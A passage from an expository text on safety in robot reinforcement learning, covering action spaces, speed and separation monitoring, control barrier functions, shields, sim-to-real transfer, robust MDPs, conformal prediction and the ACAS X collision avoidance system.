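| Joint velocity | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Hand position | 99 | 25 | 100 | 57 |
| Hand velocity | 100 | 43 | 99 | 73 |

In simulation, the reaching task hardly separates the five. On the real arm, success ranges from 6 to 100 per cent.

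Joint positions did so badly because a policy can command a target far from where the joint is. With a stiffness of 50 N·m per radian, a target one radian away commands a torque of 50 N·m at once. The position policies exceeded the robot's motion limits, such as those on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), at every step. The simulator allowed this, but the real robot smoothed the commands and passed them through a rate limiter, so it moved differently from the arm the policy had trained on. When the action was a change from the joint's measured position, which keeps each target close, success on the real robot rose to 86 per cent in reaching and 48 per cent in pushing.

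One remedy is to put the rate limiter in the simulator too, but when Aljalbout and colleagues tried this, learning got much worse. They attribute the drop to a broken Markov property, which seems right because the limiter's output depends on earlier commands that their policies did not observe. Adding the last few commands to the state should restore the property, as it does for delayed commands.

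The torque policies for pushing were all too jerky or aggressive to run safely near the table, even with extra penalties and faster control.

Joint commands also did best when the policy relied on a camera on the arm's wrist. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of action that all picked up a block at least 98 per cent of the time in simulation. In 12 trials each on a real Franka arm, joint velocities and joint position increments succeeded 12 times, hand position increments 5 times and hand velocities never. This is probably because hand commands need inverse kinematics, which turns small errors in the model of the arm into wrong joint targets and can require abrupt movements. Twelve trials give only a rough estimate of each success rate. The researchers also scaled the commands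 differently on the real arm, cutting joint velocities to a fifth of their simulated size, so the results partly reflect tuning.

Joint velocities were the most successful action for pushing the block, but not the gentlest. They moved it a median of 0.41 m with a median of 8 collisions, compared with 0.10 m and 0 collisions for joint position increments. Azimi and colleagues attribute the softer contact with position increments to the underlying controller, whose stiffness they had reduced to stop vibrations, rather than to the policy learning to avoid contact.

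Torque can still be a good choice. Kim, Berseth and colleagues (2023), in *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots*, trained a torque policy in simulation and transferred it to a human-sized two-legged robot, which they describe as a first. Position commands require tuning K and D to suit the robot and the task, and torque commands avoid much of that tuning. One possible reason the results differ is that legs benefit from yielding slightly on landing, whereas an arm working just above a rigid table has little room for error.

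### Between two decisions

The decision interval is how long each action lasts. At 2 m/s, the cart covers 0.2 m between decisions if it acts every 0.1 s and 1.0 m if it acts every 0.5 s. If an obstacle appears just after a decision, the cart keeps following its old command until the next decision. A coasting cart then needs 1.2 m to stop with the short interval and 2.0 m with the long one. If the old command was full acceleration, these distances rise to 1.42 m and 3.5 m.

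A collision can also happen between two decisions. A robot hand that sweeps sideways at 2 m/s may be 10 cm to the left of a thin post at one decision and 10 cm to the right at the next. Both states are safe, but the hand has hit the post in between. A simulator that checks for contact only at decision times would record no collision, and the learner would receive the full reward.

Shorter intervals between decisions make learning harder, because each action has less effect and its consequences appear after more steps. Aljalbout and colleagues found no benefit from running torque policies faster than 60 decisions a second. Their real arm instead had a separate safety controller running at 1,000 Hz underneath the policy.

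### Slowing down near people

Industrial robots already follow rules under which the permitted actions depend on the state. One such rule, speed and separation monitoring, requires a robot to slow down as a person approaches and to stop before the two can touch. An MDP can represent this by replacing the fixed action set A with A(s), the set permitted in state s, so that the maximum in the Bellman equation is taken only over A(s). The state must include the person's distance from the robot, and the person's speed if the rule uses it.

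The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. The current edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2, from the standards body ISO (2025), incorporates most of that specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the distance formulas now stand in a binding annex. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the specification's version:

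Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Sₚ is the protective separation distance. Sₕ is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops, assuming a speed of 1.6 m/s if theirs isn't measured. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and Sₛ is its stopping distance. C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

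The standard covers industrial robot cells, so the cart is only an illustration. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards the cart while it travels at 2 m/s. The cart takes 0.1 s to react and 1 s to stop, and the last three terms add up to 0.2 m. The person covers 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 m in that time, and the cart covers 0.2 m before braking and 1.0 m while braking. Including the last three terms, the total is 3.16 m, and the person's walking accounts for more than half of it.

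Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, solve the formula for the highest speed permitted at a distance S:

v_max = √(vₕ² + (aₛTᵣ)² + 2aₛ(S − C)) − aₛTᵣ − vₕ

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, aₛ the robot's braking, Tᵣ its reaction time and C the whole allowance for uncertainty. With the cart's numbers this gives:

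| Distance to person | Limit, person approaching at 1.6 m/s | Limit, person standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1.91 m/s | 3.15 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.33 m/s | 2.49 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.61 m/s | 1.60 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.15 m/s | 0.91 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 | 0.62 m/s |

Factories often use a simpler speed limit. In the robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot stops at an inner boundary, runs at full speed beyond an outer one, and has a speed limit that rises linearly between them. For the cart, a linear rise from zero at 0.36 m to 2 m/s at 3.16 m would stay below the exact limit throughout. The cart would have to move somewhat more slowly, for instance at 1.17 m/s instead of 1.33 m/s at a distance of 2 m.

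The calculated separation is only as accurate as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example with a robot speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. These values give a separation of 0.236 m, before any allowance for the sensor. But a robot that stops from 5 m/s in 100 ms at constant deceleration travels 250 mm, which would make the separation 0.44 m. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at only 0.5 m/s, with the sensor terms included. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, reaction times also have to cover the slowest case, including software and sensor updates. Every extra 0.1 s adds 16 cm to the separation for the person's movement alone.

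A speed limit restricts states, but the cart's policy chooses accelerations. If someone steps out 1 m ahead of a cart travelling at 2 m/s, no command can slow it to 0.61 m/s within one time step. To turn a limit on states into a set of permitted commands, the controller has to check which state each command leads to.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The cart's safety margin, h(d, v) = d − v²/4, is zero or positive as long as full braking can still stop the cart in time. A control barrier function is a margin with a limit on how much of it a single step may use up:

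h(s) − h(s′) ≤ α h(s), with 0 < α ≤ 1

Rearranging gives the usual form of the condition:

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

After k steps, h(sₖ) is at least (1 − α)ᵏ h(s₀). This bound is never negative if the robot starts in the safe set, so the robot never leaves it. The permitted set A(s) contains every action that meets the condition.

For the cart, substituting the transition equations into h gives

h(s′) = h(s) − 0.05(a + 2)(v + 0.05a)

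The last bracket is the average speed during the step. The factor (a + 2) is zero under full braking, so that command uses up no margin.

At a gap of 1.2 m and a speed of 2 m/s, h is 0.2 m. With α = 1, the condition is that h must not become negative, so the cart may hold its speed for one step, which brings h to exactly 0, and must then brake fully. With α = 0.5 it must brake at 0.98 m/s² or more in the first step, and with α = 0.1 at 1.79 m/s² or more. A cart moving at 2 m/s can hold that speed until the gap shrinks to 1.2 m with α = 1, 1.4 m with α = 0.5 and 3.0 m with α = 0.1.

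Setting α = 1 restricts the cart least but leaves no margin for error. If the brakes deliver 1.9 m/s² instead of 2, a cart that starts braking at h = 0 from 2 m/s hits the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s. The appropriate value of α also depends on the decision interval. With α = 0.1, the cart can use 65 per cent of its margin in a second if it acts every 0.1 s, but only 19 per cent if it acts every 0.5 s.

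The method works only if A(s) always contains at least one action. The cart meets this requirement because full braking is always permitted. If the margin were the gap alone, A(s) could become empty. From a gap of 0.5 m and a speed of 2 m/s, full braking would meet the condition with α = 1 for two steps, but no command would meet it at the third.

A *safety filter* applies the condition to a policy that may propose anything. It replaces the proposed action with the nearest permitted one:

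a_safe = the action a that minimises ‖a − a_policy‖², subject to h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

With α = 1 and a gap of 1.2 m, the cart's filter changes a command of +2 or +1 m/s² to 0 and leaves a command of −1 m/s² unchanged. When an action has several components, the filter changes only those it must to keep the action safe. Suppose a wheeled robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle straight ahead, and its filter limits the approach speed in m/s to the remaining distance in metres. The filter then changes a command of 1 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s sideways to 0.5 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s sideways.

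That robot can use the plain distance as its margin because its action is a velocity, which it reaches almost at once, but the cart can't because its action is an acceleration. The choice of action therefore determines which margins are valid.

The filter acts as another controller beneath the policy. Its output depends only on the current state and the proposed action, so the filtered process is still an MDP.

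### Shields built from a specification

Some safety rules are hard to express as a single number. For example, after an emergency stop, the robot must not move until someone presses reset. *Shielding* handles rules like this in systems with discrete states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an engineer writes the rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or never happen, and an algorithm builds the shield from them.

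The first step is usually to turn the formula into a *safety automaton*. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines this as a finite set of states, some of them marked safe, with a rule for updating the state after each event. Once a violation takes the automaton out of the safe states, it can never return. The reset rule needs three states: running, waiting for reset, and violated. Adding the automaton's current state to the MDP's state allows a rule that depends on past events to be checked from the current state alone.

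The algorithm then combines the automaton with a coarse model of the robot and its surroundings. It removes every state from which the controller cannot guarantee safety, and repeats this until no such states are left. The shield permits only actions guaranteed to lead to a remaining state.

For the coarse cart model with reliable brakes, the remaining moving states are those with a gap of at least 0.25 m at 1 m/s or at least 1.0 m at 2 m/s. These are exactly the moving states where h is zero or more. With a gap of 1.0 m at 1 m/s, the shield allows braking and coasting but not accelerating, which would leave the cart 0.25 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s.

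If any brake command might fail, however, no gap is large enough to guarantee a safe stop, because they could all fail. The shield would then never let the cart start. The designer therefore has to assume a limit on failures. If at most one command fails per trip, the cart needs 0.75 m at 1 m/s and 2.0 m at 2 m/s. The guarantee holds only if that assumption is true.

### The need for a model, and too much caution

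Filters and shields both need a model of the robot, which removes one attraction of reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* names this as the method's main downside, since somebody must supply at least an approximate account of which actions are unsafe and when. But this model can be much simpler than a model of the whole task. The cart's filter needs a model of braking but not of unloading. In the paper's experiments, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better. Using a simpler model answers the objection only if that model errs on the safe side. Other methods learn the margin from data, so the margin contains learning errors.

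A model that errs on the safe side leads to the opposite complaint, that the robot is too cautious to be useful. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe robots that slow down for an automated delivery vehicle as if it were a person, because their sensors can't tell the two apart. They propose adding thermal cameras, which detected people up to 4 m away in their measurements, so that machines could come closer without slowing the robot. Faroni and colleagues keep the speed limits and account for them when planning the robot's path. Their planner estimates how much each part of a route will slow the robot, and may choose a longer path away from the person if it takes less time. This consistently shortened the robot's execution time in simulation and in a real work cell.

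*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that learning under a perfect filter can reach the same best return as the original problem restricted to safe actions. The robot executes only safe actions whatever the policy proposes, and every safe policy is still available because its actions pass through unchanged. Standard convergence proofs also carry over, provided that the learner still explores enough. But a perfect filter blocks only unsafe actions, whereas the cart's filter with α = 0.1 forbids coasting at 2 m/s from 3 m away, even though 1.2 m would be enough. The theorem does not bound how much return this caution loses.

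### Training with a filter and running without one

A policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it. If the filter corrects every dangerous command without penalising the policy, training does not discourage the policy from proposing them. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, try to prevent this by filtering actions during training and penalising the policy whenever the filter intervenes.

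At each training step, the policy proposes a velocity and the filter computes the nearest one that satisfies the barrier condition. The simulated robot executes the filtered velocity, but the extra reward depends on the proposed one. It has two parts. The first is zero if the proposal meets the condition and otherwise equals the shortfall, as a negative number. The second is

exp(−‖v_policy − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

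which is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. In the earlier example, the forward command exceeded its limit by 0.5 m/s. With σ = 0.5, the two parts come to −0.5 and −0.63.

The filter has to be fast because training runs thousands of simulated robots at once. Yang and colleagues use the continuous-time form of the condition, which is linear in the velocity, so the nearest permitted velocity has an explicit formula. They prove that applying this form in discrete steps weakens the lower bound on h by an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. The guarantee covers only the sampled times, so the hand could still hit a post between two decisions.

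They tested the parts separately on a simulated robot that had to cross a flat area with obstacles, using 1,000 random layouts. These are the success rates:

| Training | With filter at run time | Without filter at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy with no safety training, which is strong evidence that the worry about dependence is justified. Adding the reward term removes most of the problem. The reward term alone does nearly as well as the combination, and 1,000 layouts are too few to distinguish 91.9 from 92.7 per cent. The combination has a clearer advantage when random disturbances affect the robot's motion, with 91.7 per cent against 87.6. The filter also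 prevented violations during training, which matters most when training happens on a real robot.

Even for the combined method, removing the filter raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. Yang and colleagues remove it on a humanoid because the robot's computing power is limited and a filter that receives a wrong position estimate will make wrong corrections. A policy trained with noisy observations can learn to allow for some of that error.

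The barrier method was tested on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with a policy that sets positions for its 12 leg joints 50 times a second. For walking among obstacles, the margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle, which the robot's camera software modelled as a cylinder. The robot avoided the obstacles without a runtime filter, even when its operator's velocity command led straight into one. For stairs, the margin was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, to keep the toes from catching. The robot couldn't see the stairs and relied on sensing its own joints and movement. It climbed 30 cm steps indoors and concrete steps of 14 and 15 cm outdoors. With a policy trained without the barrier method, it caught its feet on the indoor steps and stumbled.

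The stair policy was also trained with a modified reward for lifting the feet and a penalty on foot forces, so the barrier term may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the real robot, and the simulated failure rate of 7 per cent comes from a much simpler machine.

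## Where does the transition model come from, and what happens when it is wrong?

The cart's safety filter works only if the brakes deliver 2 m/s², and that figure is part of the transition model. Engineers obtain such models by writing equations of motion, running a physics simulator or fitting a model to recorded data.

### Equations, simulators and data

Equations of motion predict a single next state, and a noise term accounts for whatever they leave out. The cart's equations can have one noise term for the gap and one for the speed, as in Lee's docking example. If the speed noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s, one step of full braking from 2 m/s leads to a speed between about 1.76 and 1.84 m/s in 95 per cent of cases. The noise is independent from step to step, so it partly cancels out and typically changes the speed by only 0.06 m/s over ten steps. Brakes that deliver 1.5 m/s²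 instead of 2 make a difference of 0.5 m/s in the same time, always in the same direction, so the noise term gives little protection against a wrong constant in the equations.

A physics simulator numerically solves the equations of motion for many connected bodies and computes the contact forces between them. It can generate a next state but usually doesn't provide a formula for that state's probability. It needs values for masses, friction and motor strength. Lee recommends measuring the ones that matter and checking that the simulated and real robots respond alike to the same commands. Motors need particular care because their available torque usually falls as they speed up. If the simulator allows peak torque at every speed, the policy may learn movements that the real motors can't produce.

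A learned model is typically a neural network fitted to recorded states, actions and next states. It can capture effects that nobody thought to write down, but it is unreliable where data are scarce, and dangerous events are usually rare. If the brakes fail on one trip in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 recorded trips include no brake failure.

Engineers also combine these sources. *CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) put a learned model of collisions inside a standard simulator and corrected it with about ten real collisions. Policies trained in the combined simulator succeeded twice as often at a real repeated-pushing task.

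Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, while reinforcement learning needs only samples. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy network to raise its return, show why samples are enough. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is

p(τ) = ρ(s₀) Π π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where ρ is the distribution of starting states and Π multiplies over all steps. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on θ:

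∇ log p(τ) = Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

The learner can estimate the policy gradient without knowing the transition model P by running many episodes, weighting each one's gradient by its return and averaging the results. But the episodes still depend on the P that generated them. If they come from a simulator with the wrong friction, the learner improves the policy for that friction.

### Safe in the model, unsafe on the robot

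Suppose a policy is trained on a model in which the robot can brake at 2 m/s². The robot approaches the obstacle at 2 m/s and brakes fully from 1.0 m away, which in the model is just enough distance to stop. On a floor that allows only 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.33 m, so it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. The safety margin when braking began was −0.33 m on this floor, instead of the zero calculated from the model.

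Feedback can't compensate for the weaker braking. After 0.1 s the controller can observe a speed of 1.85 m/s instead of the expected 1.80 m/s, but it is already braking as hard as it can. If the brakes had been stronger than expected, it could have eased off.

The policy left no room for error because it was trained to maximize return in the model. Every step reduces the return, so the best policy in the model brakes as late as the model allows. More generally, training favors any behavior that scores well in the simulator, even if it does so only because the simulator is wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that such policies can endanger the robot and the people around it.

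*Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot that moves a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair could not move, so some policies learned to push hard against it to help place the mannequin. This would have tipped over the real chair. Somebody had to notice the problem before the researchers could fix it by enlarging the chair's collision shape in the simulator. The trained robot then stayed clear of the real chair.

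### Training on many models at once

Domain randomisation trains the policy across many simulated versions of the robot and its world. At the start of each episode the simulator draws parameters ξ, such as mass, friction and delay, from a distribution that the designer chose. With a limit ℓ on cost, for instance on the number of collisions, the problem becomes

maximise E_ξ[J_ξ(π)] subject to E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] ≤ ℓ

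where J_ξ and C_ξ are the policy's expected return and expected cost when the parameters are ξ. This replaces one MDP with a distribution over MDPs. The robot can't read ξ, so the task is partially observable, and a policy with memory may do better than one without.

Both expectations are averages over ξ. Suppose 95 per cent of the simulated floors allow braking at 2 m/s² and 5 per cent allow only 1.5 m/s². A cart moving at 2 m/s that always starts braking 1.0 m from an obstacle collides on 5 per cent of its simulated trips, which satisfies a 5 per cent limit. But a real warehouse has one floor, and if that floor allows only 1.5 m/s², the cart collides on every trip.

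Widening the range of parameters doesn't remove this problem and can make the policy less precise. Lee advises identifying the important parameters as accurately as possible and randomising them only within the remaining uncertainty.

In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues bound how far the real cost C* can exceed the simulated one:

C*(π) ≤ E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] + E_ξ[γL/(1 − γ) · D(P_ξ, P*)]

Here D is the average distance between the simulated and real next states, over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L measures how sharply the expected future cost changes between nearby states. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large difference in cost.

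They also construct an example in which every simulator is nearly right and the policy is still unsafe. In one version, the robot chooses between two actions, and the more rewarding one leads to a costly state 55 per cent of the time in simulation, which is exactly what the limit allows. In reality the figure is 60 per cent, so the policy breaks the limit. The other action would have met the limit, because it leads to the costly state 50 per cent of the time in simulation and 55 per cent in reality. Randomising over these simulators doesn't help, because they all err in the same direction.

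The method raises the cost of actions whose outcome is uncertain. It computes each action's next state in several randomised models and adds a multiple of the variance to the cost. On the cart, a command of −1.5 m/s² has the same effect on both floors, but a command of −2 m/s² slows the cart from 2 m/s to 1.80 m/s on one floor and 1.85 m/s on the other. The penalty therefore favours earlier, gentler braking, which also makes the cart safe on both floors.

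They tested the method on two real robots, with five trials per policy on a radio-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged Unitree Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots, while the penalised policies stayed within it. The penalised policies also did better at the task on the car, because the ordinary ones often overshot the target.

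The guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true model error. Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an error that they all share, as in the example with two actions. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) points out that the penalty also needs tuning for each environment. Its method tests new policies on data from the target environment before adopting them, and a test can need more data when the gap between simulator and target is larger. The method met its safety requirement on all three benchmark tasks, but the target environments were also simulated.

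### Planning for the worst model

A robust MDP replaces the average with the worst case. The designer specifies a set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions for each state and action, and the Bellman equation gains a minimum:

V(s) = maxₐ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Grand-Clément relates this to a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent then picks the transition probabilities.

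Suppose the designer of the coarse cart model, which acts every 0.5 s, knows only that between 10 and 30 per cent of brake commands fail. At a gap of 0.25 m and a speed of 1 m/s, the worst failure rate is 30 per cent, so braking has a value of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−11) = 3.0, compared with 7.0 before. At 1.0 m and 2 m/s, successful braking leads to the 0.25 m state and gives −1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 1.7. The robust value of braking there is 0.7 × 1.7 + 0.3 × (−11) = −2.11, compared with 3.67 before.

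The equation requires that the opponent can choose separately for each state and action, a condition called *rectangularity*. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that robust value iteration then converges as ordinary value iteration does, although finding the worst model can add a lot of computation to each sweep. Without such a condition, the problem is strongly NP-hard, according to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), so a fast exact algorithm for the general case is unlikely to exist.

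Rectangularity can make the calculated worst case worse than anything that could actually happen. At 0.75 m and 1 m/s, a failed brake command does no harm, because the cart coasts closer to the unloading point. The worst failure rate for braking there is therefore 10 per cent, while at 0.25 m it is 30 per cent. The robust equation combines the two and gives braking at 0.75 m a value of 0.65. If the failure rate were the same at both distances, the value would be 3.9 at 10 per cent and 0.88 at 30 per cent. To reduce this excess caution, researchers introduced "r-rectangular" sets, in which a few shared factors determine all the transitions. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports the surprising result that the worst case for these sets is the same as if the transitions for each state and action varied independently within the ranges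 the factors allow.

A larger set can also make the robot more cautious. If the cart must be safe on floors that allow decelerations from 1.5 to 2 m/s², it can brake at 1.5 m/s² from 1.33 m away, which takes 0.17 s longer than braking at the last moment on a good floor. If the set includes an icy floor that allows only 0.5 m/s², the cart must start braking 4 m away, which takes 1.5 s longer. If the brakes might not work at all, the cart in the coarse model stays at rest half a metre from the obstacle, because setting off has a value of −10.9 and staying put has a value of −10.

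### Putting bounds on prediction error

A designer can also estimate the model's error from data using *conformal prediction*, which doesn't assume any particular distribution of errors. Suppose an engineer records 99 new trips and measures how far each stopping point was from the model's prediction. The error on the next trip will be no larger than the 90th smallest of these errors with a probability of at least 90 per cent, if the trip takes place under the same conditions. If that bound is 0.12 m and the model predicts a stop 0.25 m from the obstacle, the cart should stop between 0.13 and 0.37 m away.

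Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, extend this to whole trajectories. They fit a neural network to the robot's motion and use it to predict the state at each future step under the policy. They then draw a region around each prediction, as large as the conformal bound. The trajectory passes the safety check if none of these regions overlaps the unsafe set. They also train the policy to keep the regions safe over a horizon that grows during training.

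The bounds must hold at all steps at once, with a total error probability of 10 per cent. One method divides the 10 per cent equally between the steps. Over 50 steps, each gets 0.2 per cent, so with the study's 1,000 calibration trajectories, each step's bound is the second-largest error observed at that step. The study also used a method that calibrates a single score for the whole trajectory, which mostly gave similar results.

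They then checked 2,000 new starting states. If a fraction f of them pass, the probability that the robot stays safe is at least

(f − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

with N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The square root allows for having checked only a sample of starting states. Even if every trajectory passes, the formula gives (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. A stronger guarantee would need a smaller α, which makes the regions larger and the check harder to pass.

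The study covered seven simulated settings, including lane following and drone flight. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, its new method verified safety with high probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 s), while none of the five comparison methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, some comparison methods matched the new method's guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

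The method assumes that the controller observes the full state, and its guarantee applies only to the conditions under which the engineer collected the calibration data. A bound calibrated on a dry floor isn't guaranteed to hold on a wet one, because conformal prediction measures the model's error under the calibration conditions and doesn't predict how that error will change.

### Does safety transfer along with task success?

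Most sim-to-real studies report how often the robot completes its task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues that this measure can hide a failed safety assumption, since an arm may place objects accurately while exceeding its force limits.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) measured both. It compared three policies for a Franka arm in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real attempts for each of the 12 combinations. Simulated and real rates were strongly correlated for task success (r = 0.91) but not for safety violations (r = 0.09). With only 12 pairs, the true correlation for violations could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, but it is still clearly weaker than the correlation for success. The kinds of unsafe behavior did carry over. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. A simulator may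 therefore help identify what can go wrong without giving a good estimate of how often it will.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) found the opposite pattern in 500 real trials with a wheeled Jackal robot. Its success rate fell from 98.3 per cent in simulation to 90.0 per cent, but its safety rate stayed at about 99 per cent. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, and the policy was deliberately conservative. The task may also explain part of the difference, because a robot that keeps its distance from everything, unlike an arm that reaches among objects, doesn't depend on an accurate model of contact.

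Policies can also fail when the task changes but the physics stays the same. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) looks for such failures with a *certificate*, a function that assigns a number to each state and task. This number must be zero or positive in the safe states of the example trajectories and negative in unsafe states. It must also decrease at each step until the robot reaches its goal, and from one task in a series to the next. If all these conditions hold, every example trajectory reaches its goal safely.

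They train a neural network to approximate such a function on four or five tasks, then run policies on 6 or 15 new ones and count the states that violate a condition. In simulations with cars and robot arms, policies with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. This link is partly built in, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. Violations were most common with obstacles, occurring in over 90 per cent of states in some runs. The count is most useful for showing where on a route a policy stops making progress.

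The proof covers only the example trajectories, so a low count on a new task is evidence of safety but doesn't guarantee it. The new tasks differ only in the robot's start and goal. The motion is deterministic and follows the same equations throughout, so the study didn't test a change like the cart's slippery floor.

### People and other robots

When other agents share the space, their decisions become part of the transition model. If a person near the cart takes action b with probability σ(b | s), then

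P(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where T describes the physics and the sum runs over everything the person might do. An engineer can measure braking on a test track, but σ depends on what people notice, want and expect.

Simulator designers have to choose σ, and the policy adapts to their choice. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a policy can learn that it never needs to brake for them. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small drone among obstacles, some moving at random and others towards the drone. This training covers some hostile behavior, but people rarely move in either way. Learned pedestrian-avoidance systems such as CADRL also have to assume something about how people move.

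People may also change their behavior in response to the robot. Once warehouse staff know that the cart always stops for them, they may step in front of it more often. The cart would then have to brake hard more often than data from its first week would suggest. The transition model depends on the policy in this case, so a policy that was optimal for the old data may stop being optimal once people adapt to it. The same happens when several robots learn at once, since each update to one robot's policy changes the transition model for the others.

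The separation formula for industrial robots largely avoids the need to predict people's decisions, because by default it treats them as walking towards the robot. This is robust, but the robot has to keep extra distance.

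## What do complete formulations of collision avoidance look like?

A collision avoidance system for airliners and a robot moving among pedestrians both have to act without knowing what the other aircraft or people will do. The designers of ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend, wrote a probability model of how aircraft move in close encounters and solved the resulting MDP by working backwards. CADRL, a method for robots in crowds, learns from simulated encounters because it has no reliable model of the people around the robot.

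### ACAS X: five state variables and seven advisories

Large airliners carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It locates nearby aircraft by radio, extrapolates their paths and its own in straight lines, and tells the pilot to climb or descend if the paths come too close. Its designers refined the rules by hand over decades, and the rules are now hard to change. The designers also assumed that pilots would respond in a standard way. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how this assumption failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. One crew followed TCAS while the other followed a conflicting instruction from air traffic control, and the two aircraft collided. Reversing the advice to the first crew would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic didn't allow it.

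MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped to design TCAS, developed ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, set out a research prototype, whose numbers differ from those in certified equipment. Its state has five variables:

- h, the altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own
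- ḣ₀, the vertical speed of one's own aircraft
- ḣ₁, the vertical speed of the other aircraft
- τ, the time in seconds until the two are closest horizontally
- s_RA, the current advisory and the seconds left until the pilot responds to it

The variable τ replaces both distance and closing speed. Two aircraft 10 km apart closing at 500 m/s have the same τ as two aircraft 5 km apart closing at 250 m/s, so one table covers both cases.

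The variable s_RA augments the state to account for pilot delay. The prototype assumes that a pilot takes 5 s to respond to a first advisory and 3 s to respond to a changed one. Because a new advisory cancels the old one, the state needs only the latest advisory and a countdown, which together have 23 values. A queue of the last five commands, chosen from seven, would have 16,807.

The actions are seven advisories, including "clear of conflict", which means no advisory. A first advisory can only be to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 m/s) or more, and the model assumes that the pilot responds with an acceleration of a quarter of g. The other four are follow-up advisories at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute that strengthen, weaken or reverse an earlier one, and for these the model assumes a third of g. The permitted actions therefore depend on the state. For example, the system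 cannot start with a descent at 2,500 feet per minute.

The pilot's 5 s response delay makes late advisories much less effective. A level aircraft that receives a climb advisory 20 s before closest approach gains about 336 feet by then, but only about 86 feet if the advisory comes 10 s before.

### The encounter model and the costs

A pilot who is not following an advisory could make any reasonable maneuver, so the prototype gives the aircraft a random vertical acceleration each second, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet/s² (0.9 m/s²). Both aircraft move this way until a pilot responds to an advisory. That pilot then accelerates exactly as the advisory assumes.

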